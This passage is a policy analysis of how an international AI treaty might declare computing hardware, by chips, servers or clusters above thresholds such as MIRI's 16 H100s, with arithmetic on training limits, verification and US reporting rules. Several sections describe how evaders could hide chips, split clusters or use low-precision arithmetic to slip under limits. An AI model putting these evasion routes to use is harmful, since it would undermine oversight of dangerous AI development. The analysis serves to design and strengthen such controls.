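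A count of servers can also miss accelerators added to partly filled machines. An owner might buy and declare 125 eight-GPU servers with only four GPUs in each, then double their capacity by adding 500 more without changing the number of servers. One possible solution comes from the export entry for whole computers, which takes account of the largest configuration an assembly was designed for. A treaty could similarly have owners declare how many accelerators each server holds and how many it could hold.

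Some of the largest owners, including cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, design machines for their own data centers instead of buying standard servers, often around their own chips. These machines may have no public specification, and if a company never sells them, there is no sales record to compare with its declaration. Google also connects its TPUs directly to one another across many servers, which makes it harder to say where one machine ends.

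A treaty body could test unfamiliar designs. A US rule on chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), already requires similar testing. Exporters must state each product's processing performance, memory bandwidth, connection speed and peak power use. An independent laboratory checks the product's capabilities, and it may test a representative sample instead of every chip. The treaty body could test each server design in the same way and publish its capacity, although cloud companies might object to showing their designs to foreign inspectors.

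A more basic problem is that a verifier couldn't use the world total of servers to check whether any computing capacity was missing from the declarations. Few factories make advanced accelerators, but many companies can assemble servers, and an owner with the right parts can rearrange 1,000 eight-GPU machines into 2,000 four-GPU machines without obtaining another chip.

The best reply to most of these objections is that each server's entry can state the number and type of chips inside. An entry might give the server's address, its serial number and "eight H100s, no empty slots". The verifier could then add up the accelerators in all declared servers and compare the total with factory output, after allowing for chips in storage or transit. Owners would file fewer entries, and differences in server size would no longer distort the total.

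Nuclear arms control offers some precedent for such entries. Under several treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, reported the number, types and locations of the nuclear weapons the treaties limited. Baker notes that each side checked the other's reports with satellites and with on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurements. Servers would be harder to check this way because there are far more of them and a technician can change the contents of one in an afternoon.

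Inspectors could open a random sample of servers. If an owner had taken four accelerators from each of 125 servers at a site with 1,250, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of those servers. If the owner had instead emptied 63 servers and left the cases in place, the chance would fall to about 79%. Opening servers wouldn't expose accelerators borrowed from another site unless the declaration also listed the identifiers of the chips in each server, which would make it a chip registry sorted by machine.

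## The case for declaring only clusters above a capacity threshold

Training a powerful AI model on a handful of chips takes too long. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. One eight-H100 server running at half its theoretical speed would need about 24 years to do the same work, so developers connect thousands of chips. A treaty could therefore require states to declare only installations large enough for dangerous work, and people with less hardware would have nothing to report.

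Baker and colleagues restrict their study of verification to "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for multiple months. At that scale, verifiers can oversee the development and mass deployment of the most advanced models without intruding on smaller projects. The restriction also limits the harm verification could do by exposing trade secrets, slowing innovation and concentrating power. One example of this scale is 5,000 H100s running at half speed for three months, which perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, more than six times as many as training DeepSeek-V3 required.

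*What role can compute play in AI governance*, published by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists excluding small-scale computing as the first of its five principles. It contrasts industrial data centers with a small academic cluster or the GPU in a PlayStation 5.

An inspector also learns immediately from a cluster entry which chips work together. A numerical threshold leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerous AI facility". Scher and colleagues make this point about their training limits and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

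### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft's unit of declaration is a "covered chip cluster", defined as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Most of this wording affects which owners have to declare.

The draft uses "AI chips" mainly to mean chips designed for AI, but says other hardware may count if an owner could repurpose it effectively. An RTX 4090 gaming card has about a third of the capacity of an H100 under the rating in US export rules, so 48 of these cards would slightly exceed the threshold. An esports venue with 50 top-end gaming computers might therefore have to be declared. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, which negotiators could use to exempt such venues.

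A cluster's "effective" capacity in the draft is just the sum of its chips' ratings. Nobody has to measure how well the chips work together, and poor connections between them don't lower the total. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The total is therefore easy to check, since an inspector needs only the number of chips and their models.

The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is newer. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced it in April 2026. A single ordinary server with eight AMD MI300X chips has a capacity of only about 10.6 H100-equivalents but holds 1,536 gigabytes, so it now has to be declared because of its memory alone. The draft's own example of 32 Google TPU v6e chips is the reverse case, with nearly 30 H100-equivalents of capacity but only 1,024 gigabytes of memory.

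The draft then gives three ways in which chips can belong to the same cluster, and any one of them is enough.

The simplest way for chips to count as a cluster is to be in the same place. Scher and colleagues give the example of three eight-H100 servers in one building. The servers don't have to be connected or even switched on, so crates of new chips in a warehouse would count. They don't need to have the same owner either. If three companies each rent space for one server in a shared data center, the 24 chips together exceed the threshold. The companies might not know about each other, but the draft makes the state responsible for declaring the chips, and the state could collect the information from the landlord. The draft doesn't define how close together chips must be, so it is unclear whether two buildings on a university campus are one place or two.

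Under the draft, chips in different places form a cluster if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. Scher and colleagues chose this figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Servers built for AI training far exceed it, since a typical H100 server has eight network ports that can each carry 400 gigabits per second. One difficulty is that enough slow connections would also add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. On a literal reading, 30 machines in 30 homes with gigabit internet might qualify as a cluster if they were exchanging data.

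Under the third test, chips form a cluster if someone has networked them "to perform workloads together", regardless of distance or link speed. This test covers clusters that the other two miss, but an inspector can't apply it just by looking at the equipment. She needs evidence of what the chips are doing, so it is the hardest of the three to use against an owner who has split up hardware to avoid declaring it.

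Once a group of chips qualifies, the state must list in the register the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, their connections, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where available. The cluster therefore determines who must declare, but much of the entry describes individual chips.

### Why MIRI chose 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly to fit their training limits of 10^22 operations (approval needed) and 10^24 (prohibited). They assume that an evader would use 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), in which an H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and would achieve half that speed in practice. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform

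16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At this rate, they reach 10^22 operations in about 7.3 days and 10^24 in about two years. In 16-bit arithmetic, both would take twice as long. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that a two-year training run would be longer than any before it, and that someone might detect it.

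Evaders gain from using 8-bit arithmetic because the draft adjusts for bit length in its capacity limits but not in its training limits. An H100 has the same capacity rating in 8-bit as in 16-bit, yet every 8-bit operation counts in full towards a training limit. An owner can therefore halve the time needed to reach that limit without adding any declarable capacity. Newer chips can also do 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit speed. If a developer could train a whole model that way, hardware just below the threshold would reach 10^24 operations in about a year. Training at such low precision is harder to do well, so the model might be worse.

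The two-year figure also does not account for the draft's stricter limit on further training of existing models. Many developers have published their models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and anyone who has downloaded them can train the model further. The draft prohibits doing so with more than 10^23 operations, which sixteen H100s could reach in about 73 days using 8-bit arithmetic. Undeclared hardware could therefore be used to make a prohibited change to an existing model, even though building a prohibited model from scratch would take too long to be practical.

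Cost was another consideration. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues say very few individuals own that many. A few old games consoles would not reach the threshold. Small institutions might reach it, though. A university department with three H100 servers would have to declare them, even though they might be the kind of small academic cluster that LCFI contrasts with industrial computing.

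The threshold could also have been lower. According to a footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website, 16 H100s is twice the limit that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision. They chose not to start there, partly because small sites are hard to find. MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

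### Capacity thresholds in other proposals

Two other proposals set much higher thresholds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent extinction from AI for at least 20 years, would require a licence for computing above 10^17 operations per second and prohibit anything above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes 10^18 and 10^20 for the same two limits in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He gives his reasons in its chapter on preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), *How to not build AGI*.

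An appendix to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes a capacity threshold for hardware. Chips in a fast cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue working. His limit of 10^20 operations per second applies instead to the speed at which any one AI system runs. A company could own hardware with several times that capacity, as long as no single system exceeded the limit.

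The table converts the figures into numbers of H100s, rounded for the two proposals that give plain operations per second.

| Proposal | Operations per second | Consequence above this level | H100s, 16-bit | H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | Declaration and monitoring | 16 | 16 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 | Licence | 100 | 50 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^18 | Reporting and remote permission | 1,000 | 500 |
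| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 | Prohibited | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^20 | Prohibited for any one AI system | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The 8-bit column shows why a threshold in operations per second needs to specify a precision. Without one, the owner of 700 H100s could argue that they fall below a threshold of 10^18, while a regulator could argue that they exceed it. Newer chips leave even more room for disagreement. Aguirre writes that 10^18 operations per second corresponds very roughly to 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's B200s, but in 16-bit arithmetic, reaching the threshold would take about 440 B200s. His figures are about right if the H100s use 16-bit numbers and the B200s use 4-bit numbers, which is plausible for chips running a finished model but much less so for chips training one. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by using a rating that takes bit length into account.

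Much of the difference between the proposals comes from their training limits. Scher and colleagues prohibit training above 10^24 operations, whereas the other two proposals prohibit it above 10^27, a thousand times as much, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Those two proposals also regulate training from 10^25 operations. The next table shows how long the largest cluster outside each proposal's regime would need, at half its 16-bit speed, to reach that proposal's training limits.

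| Proposal | Largest cluster outside the regime | Time to regulated training | Time to prohibited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 15 days | 4 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | About 100 H100s | 6 years | 630 years |
| Keep the Future Human | About 1,000 H100s | 8 months | 63 years |

By this measure, the MIRI threshold is the most lenient of the three, although it is the lowest in absolute terms. A draft that prohibited training at 10^24 operations with the same margin as *A Narrow Path* would have to set its declaration threshold at a fraction of a single H100's capacity. Scher and colleagues accept a smaller margin because a lower threshold would affect more ordinary owners and be even harder to enforce.

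The proposals set different training limits because they are meant to prevent different things, and because nobody knows how much computing is dangerous. MIRI wants to stop anyone from training superintelligence but says it can't tell how many operations that would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and therefore sets its limit below the number of operations used to train existing advanced models. Aguirre started from a limit larger than any training run at the time. He wants it to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and concedes that it probably wouldn't prevent powerful AGI unless it were quite low. He relies on strict legal liability and safety regulation to manage systems below the limit.

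*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, 2025) reports that experts were also divided over what role training-compute thresholds should play, although they generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

### Is 16 too low?

One objection to the MIRI threshold is that much larger training runs have already happened without a catastrophe. The largest known runs at the time of the draft were estimated at around 5 × 10^26 operations. Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would need nearly 2,000 years to perform that many.

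A critic might therefore start from a looser target, such as that an undeclared cluster would need 50 years to match those runs. If algorithms improved tenfold, matching them would take 5 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold could be about 64 H100s, four times as high. More universities and small companies could then keep using their hardware without reporting it.

MIRI's reasoning implies that this starts from the wrong number. The draft sets its limit at 10^24 operations, 1/500 of the computation in those runs, because algorithms will have improved by the time a treaty takes effect and existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. MIRI mentions AI companies that can't rule out their models helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, and signs that AI is speeding up AI research. If the threshold were 64 H100s, an undeclared cluster using 8-bit arithmetic could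 reach the draft's limit in six months, which would be a practical length for a secret training run.

This reply depends on the case for a limit of 10^24 operations. Someone who thinks training becomes dangerous at 10^27 has no reason to worry about 64 H100s, or even 1,000. MIRI calls its own figure a best guess and says it isn't committed to that number.

A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong post about the limits raised the opposite objection, that they might be too high. The commenter thought it possible that someone could build superintelligence with only 10^20 operations, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. The commenter considered a limit that low very impractical to enforce, and so argued for a plan that doesn't depend on one. If that many operations are enough, no cluster threshold would help, and declaring every accelerator wouldn't help much either, because a single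 chip would be enough.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The cluster threshold would have to fall at the same rate to provide the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s would need to be about five after one year and below two after two years.

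Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, puts the gain at about sixfold a year, and MIRI has said the recent trend appears to be much faster than threefold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of seven. A jump like that would give treaty officials little time to respond.

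A model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2026 would be legal under both of the proposals that prohibit training above 10^27 operations. But the cluster that trained it would still exceed the thresholds for declaring or licensing hardware. At half their 8-bit speed, 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100 H100s would take more than 30 years. A company that wants to release several new models a year needs a much larger cluster.

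That margin could disappear quickly. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer in late 2028 could match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations by using only about 2.8 × 10^24. A cluster just below Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, could do this in roughly a month with 8-bit arithmetic. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, it would take about four months. At the sixfold rate, sixteen H100s would need more than five years with 2028 algorithms, but only about 11 months with 2029 algorithms. These figures assume that the improvements also work on small clusters, which isn't certain. If they do, a threshold in the hundreds or thousands of chips might provide only a few years of protection unless officials kept lowering it.

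Hardware is also getting cheaper. Keep the Future Human cites a study in which the cost of the same computing performance fell by about 30% a year. If that continued, the capacity of 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 in 2030, compared with $500,000 in 2025. Many more people and small businesses could then exceed the MIRI threshold. Aguirre expects a fixed threshold to eventually apply to very small clusters or even individual GPUs. A threshold may therefore start to cover ordinary owners even as it becomes too high to prevent dangerous training.

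Scher and colleagues try to slow the first of these processes by restricting research into better AI algorithms. They acknowledge that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the hardware limits useful. Developers doing monitored training could use only methods on an approved list. MIRI describes the remaining risk as a gamble that any secret research won't make 10^22 operations enough for superintelligence. A treaty that required clusters to be declared but didn't restrict research would have to lower its threshold much more often.

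Both Aguirre and the MIRI draft let an international body change the limits. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical agency can change the size of covered clusters immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China would each have a veto there. Aguirre's agency could lower its computing limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that proved safe.

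The clusters newly covered by each reduction would also be smaller and harder to find than those already covered. If the limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, someone with 12 H100s would have to declare them for the first time, and the agency might have no record of them. Under the draft, governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and watch for new clusters, but they wouldn't have to keep a register of the loose chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues left this out partly because they don't expect many such chips to remain unaccounted for once states have listed the ones in clusters. If they are wrong, the agency would be looking for these chips years after the best sales records had gone out of date.

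## The case for using different units at different stages

Treaty drafters could have states count chips when companies make and sell them, and declare clusters where operators use them. When a chip leaves the factory, it doesn't belong to any cluster yet, so an official can only count chips. Once an operator has installed it, the official also needs to know which other chips it works with.

Avellar separates three things that an export official might want to check: where a chip is, who has it, and what they use it for. Production and sales records help with the first two, and cluster declarations help with the third.

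Several groups of researchers support some version of this approach. Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips but also monitor data-center construction, and in March 2026 MIRI again recommended prioritizing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes registering powerful chips at the factory and having certified auditors regularly visit the large facilities that house them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests limiting chip tracking to the types or quantities of chips that raise fewer concerns about personal privacy.

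*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed list of what to register. It studies AI chips fitted with a second, tamper-resistant processor that can prove how the owner is using the chip. Its proposed registry would cover these chips, other AI chips, data centers, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, with different checks for each. For an ordinary AI chip, inspectors would check that the registered owner still has it and hasn't added it to a powerful unregistered cluster. At a data center they would look for unregistered clusters, and at a factory they would look for production lines making unregistered chips.

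### How the MIRI draft combines chips and clusters

In the MIRI draft, monitoring of new chips begins when factories make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory. It continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, and ends when someone installs the chips in a declared cluster. A factory that the treaty's technical agency can't monitor must stop making AI chips until it can. After installation, the cluster's declaration covers the chips. The state must update its register at least every 90 days, and to move chips it must give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval.

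Scher and colleagues consider monitoring chip production feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. China's emerging domestic industry complicates monitoring. If monitoring production proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban new AI chips. That would also prevent their permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to check what the factories were making.

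The draft is much less strict about chips outside any covered cluster. States needn't register them. They must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, but according to the commentary, this applies only above one H100-equivalent. Two RTX 4090 gaming cards would fall below that threshold, but a single B200, equal to about 2.3 H100s, would exceed it.

Scher and colleagues don't require registration because they expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for, and because whistleblowers and other sources should help reveal new clusters. It is uncertain whether the number would be small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but roughly a million of the others. Many of those are probably in clusters that states would have to declare,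 but if only 1% of the world total were in groups too small to declare, that would still be about 200,000 chips.

The draft is also unclear about new loose chips. Read literally, it keeps every new chip under monitoring until someone installs it in a declared cluster. A university that bought four chips for a small server would never install them in one, so either small buyers couldn't have new chips or the agency would track those chips indefinitely. Indefinite tracking would amount to a registry of every chip made after the agreement began. In either case, the untracked loose chips would mostly be old ones.

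### Does the search for hidden chips end?

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper builds on the MIRI draft and divides enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored facilities, which it calls preventing escape from the control regime; ensuring that new chips reach those facilities; and finding existing chips outside them. Cluster declarations help with the monitored facilities, and production records help with the new chips. Finding hidden chips depends on intelligence, inspections and old sales records.

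Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden stock only when the agreement begins, because nobody can add to it afterwards. Any chips already hidden would matter less over time, since AI chips are typically useful for only a few years. This is a strong reason to count chips at the factory even in a treaty that is mainly about clusters.

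In practice, the search would probably last longer. Inspectors wouldn't know when they had found the last hidden chip, and Scher and colleagues expect intelligence gathering to continue after all covered clusters are registered. Thieves might also steal chips during transport. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that such theft gets easier as a violation requires fewer chips, but they don't think it would make tracking fail at any particular cluster size.

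The search would also have to resume whenever officials lowered the threshold and smaller groups of old chips became covered clusters. As a possible solution, Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, much like Scher and Thiergart's stocktake, and set a fairly low registration threshold for data-center chips. They expect a registry to be cheap to run, and it would make extending oversight to smaller owners easier later. They also expect high coverage because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips, but they concede that a census couldn't prove that no government had a secret data center.

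Scher and colleagues argue that old chips can't be ignored, even though new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing capacity, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that an evader could combine old, unregistered hardware with new, tracked hardware, keeping the tracked part of a training run below the legal limit while the whole run exceeded it.

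Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for a similar problem, in which someone combines small violations on declared and undeclared hardware. If a certain amount of computing would be dangerous, inspectors could look for half that amount on each kind of hardware.

### Declaring the largest clusters first

States could also phase in the cluster declarations. The MIRI draft gives them 120 days to declare every covered cluster, but its commentary describes an alternative in which states would declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. This would give intelligence agencies time to improve their methods before they had to look for small sites. Scher and colleagues compare this approach to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because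 they were difficult to detect.

The drawback is that states would have more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. For example, a site with 90,000 H100s would have 40 days before its deadline, and its owner could move 5,000 of the chips elsewhere and declare the rest.

The timetable in an appendix to the draft allows two years for the smallest clusters, although the treaty text sets a 120-day limit. The last column below shows how long the smallest cluster in each size range, running at half its 8-bit speed, would take to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations.

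| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Authorities should have registered it by | Time to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each registration deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in that range would need to reach the training limit. That cluster couldn't finish a prohibited training run before its deadline, but larger clusters in the same range could. For example, a cluster with 9,000 H100s could reach the limit in about 31 hours but might remain unregistered until day 10.

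The appendix reduces this risk by requiring all owners of covered clusters to report them to their own government on the first day. Inspectors would also go straight to the major data centers to prevent anyone from removing chips. The later deadlines would mainly give the authorities time to find clusters that owners hadn't reported. This seems better than staggering the declarations, because an owner who moved chips in the second week would already have declared them or lied about them. First-day reporting would help less if the government receiving the reports was also hiding chips.

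### When the two records disagree

A treaty that uses both units gives verifiers two records to compare. Scher and colleagues propose that each government check declared clusters against manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, while foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales data. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors catalogue the chip identifiers at a site and match them to the declared inventory.

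*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip tracking to the accounts nuclear facilities keep of their material. Chips should be easier to account for in one respect, since inspectors can count them exactly without weighing or sampling them. The records could still disagree for innocent reasons.

Suppose production records show that manufacturers delivered 100,000 accelerators, each equivalent to one H100, to a country over a year, and the country's cluster declarations account for 93,000 of them. The table uses invented figures to give one possible explanation for the other 7,000.

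| Explanation | Chips | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| In storage or installed since the last declaration | 3,600 | Delivery records and the next declaration |
| In groups too small to declare | 1,400 | Sales records and visits to some buyers |
| Moved to another country | 700 | The other country's declaration |
| Returned to the manufacturer or destroyed | 500 | Return records and destruction certificates |
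| Counted incorrectly | 400 | Identifiers or an inspection |
| No explanation found | 400 | Further investigation |

Timing alone could explain the gap. At 100,000 chips a year, 7,000 chips arrive in about 26 days, and under the MIRI draft a declaration could be up to 90 days old. A misunderstanding about units could also explain it. A GB200 superchip holds two GPUs, so an operator with 14,000 GPUs in these superchips would under-declare by 7,000 if it entered the number of superchips instead.

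Other mistakes could hide missing chips. If a data-center operator and one of its tenants both declared the same 2,000 chips, the declarations would cover only 91,000 distinct chips, and the true gap would be 9,000. With enough double counting, the totals could match even if thousands of chips were in a secret facility.

Identifiers would resolve much of this. They would expose double counting and show which 7,000 chips were missing from the declarations, so that inspectors could ask the last known holder of each one. Baker and colleagues say that declaring individual chips isn't strictly necessary but makes verification easier. Here it would make a large difference, because if the cluster entries gave only total capacity, inspectors would know the size of the gap but have little idea where to look. The MIRI draft requires identifiers only where they are available, which leaves a weakness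 for older hardware. Drafters who combined the two units to avoid listing individual chips would lose much of the benefit.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings first with requests for clarification, which a permanent commission of experts from the treaty's members could handle. If the answers were unsatisfactory, inspectors could concentrate on the companies or sites involved, then ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could demand that a state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

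A shutdown over the last 400 chips would be hard to justify, since they are only 0.4% of deliveries. But at half their 8-bit speed, they could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about a month, so inspectors couldn't safely ignore them. A state might also leave a similar number unexplained every year and have 2,000 after five years. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter states from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one.

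## How much reporting each unit requires

The best public count of accelerators comes from Epoch AI, which estimates sales using chip makers' revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* puts total sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the same 20.2 million as chips, so their figures for chips with known owners measure capacity rather than the number of chips.

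The number of physical chips happens to be similar. The rows of Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table add up to about 20.7 million accelerators. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which lowers the total to about 19.6 million. The table covers only part of the last quarter of 2025, so 20 million is a reasonable estimate for the end of that year. Companies sold roughly 9 million accelerators in 2025. If they sold as many in 2026, a registry starting now would need nearly 30 million entries.

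The length of a chip list is a poor measure of capacity. By Epoch's figures, Google has acquired about 2.4 million of its TPU v5e chips, and NVIDIA has sold about 2.5 million B200s and B300s. The two groups would need nearly the same number of entries, but the NVIDIA chips have about 14 times the capacity.

Twenty million chips would fill 2.5 million servers at eight chips per server, or 5 million at four. If every chip sat in a 72-GPU rack that counted as one server, there would be under 280,000 servers.

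At a few hundred characters each, 20 million entries would fit on a memory stick, but keeping them up to date is more work. Sales of 9 million chips a year mean about 25,000 new entries a day, and each chip needs at least three reports, for its manufacture, sale and installation. Software could process nearly all of these 75,000 daily reports, but if one in a thousand contained an error, staff would have 75 new discrepancies to resolve every day.

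### How many clusters there are

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI clusters by size, but total capacity limits how many there can be. For example, 20.2 million H100-equivalents can form at most 2,020 clusters of 10,000 each. The table shows this maximum for several cluster sizes, next to 2023 estimates of how many data centers have enough power for a cluster of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten take these estimates from a study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

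| Minimum size in H100-equivalents | Most clusters possible, end of 2025 | Data centers of all kinds, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 202 | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 20,200 | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 202,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
| 16 | 1.26 million | No estimate |

The 2023 figures include data centers without any AI chips, probably miss many company-owned and Chinese facilities, and predate most of the recent construction. They also count data centers rather than clusters, and one building can hold several clusters.

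The true number of clusters is probably far below the ceiling at every size, because much of the hardware is in a few very large sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A treaty declaration with fewer than a hundred entries could therefore cover nearly half of all capacity.

Small clusters are much harder to estimate. If 2% of the capacity at the end of 2025 was in clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, averaging 40, there would be about 10,000 of them. The 2% is a guess, and at 5% there would be about 25,000. Either way, a list of clusters above the MIRI threshold would probably be hundreds of times shorter than a list of chips. The MIRI draft requires states to update entries every 90 days, so 10,000 entries would mean about 40,000 updates a year, fewer than a chip registry would receive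 in a day.

The definition of a cluster also affects how much hardware is declared. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The rest was in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. A chip registry would include all of this idle hardware, and the MIRI draft would include it wherever enough chips were stored together. But if chips counted as a cluster only once networked, between a fifth and two-fifths of the world's capacity would have been left out of the declaration.

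### Large owners and small owners

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies combined had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

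About 3.4 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the total, belonged to other owners that Epoch AI doesn't break down. Epoch says they include dozens of neoclouds, scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories, and companies that buy hardware for their own models. Some of the hardware belongs to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the US support but companies mostly own.

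If a treaty required an entry for every accelerator, the five largest companies would probably file most of the entries, but small owners could make up most of the reporting parties. Suppose 1% of accelerators, or 200,000, belong to people and institutions that own an average of four H100s each. These 50,000 owners would file 1% of the entries.

Declaring servers would hardly reduce that number. Someone with four H100s in one machine would file one entry instead of four, but would still have to learn the rules, register with an authority and report when the machine moved. A cluster threshold of 16 H100s would exempt nearly all of the 50,000. The exceptions would mainly be owners who keep their machines in shared data centers, where the MIRI draft counts everyone's chips together.

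With a low cluster threshold, the large companies would no longer file most of the entries, because a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents and a university room with 24 H100s would each be one entry. If there are about 10,000 small clusters and the five largest companies have a few hundred sites between them, small owners would file most of the entries while holding very little of the capacity. At a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost all entries would again come from very large companies.

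Drafters also have to decide who files. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025, but they rented nearly all of it, so they would file very few entries if only owners had to report. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX site in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership can also be unclear, because outside investors sometimes hold shares in a data center through a joint venture. Making the operator of each site responsible for filing would be simpler, because every site has an operator, whoever owns the chips.

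### What the US government asked companies to report

The American government came close to requiring regular cluster declarations. In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but didn't have to list its chips.

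Executive Order 14110 set an interim definition of a cluster, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. It covered machines in a single data center, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Like some of the treaty proposals, the order did not specify the bit length of those operations, so its threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or half as many at 8-bit.

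In September 2024, BIS proposed making this a quarterly duty. Companies would have reported clusters and training runs above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months, and then answered follow-up questions. The proposal kept the order's capacity threshold but raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

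That estimate fits what Epoch AI has found since. In its list of record-holding sites, Epoch puts the largest data center of August 2024 at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 on 2 September, days before BIS published its proposal. Even at that size, it was about 1% below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic.

The number of companies reporting would have risen quickly. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, reaching 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. But BIS had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so companies never began filing the quarterly reports.

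A cluster declaration can require little reporting. Under the order, fifteen companies filing quarterly would send BIS 60 reports a year. But the order didn't test whether such a declaration would satisfy a rival government, because BIS could rely on American courts and penalties to deter false reports and didn't need to prove to anyone else that its list was complete.

### What US export rules count

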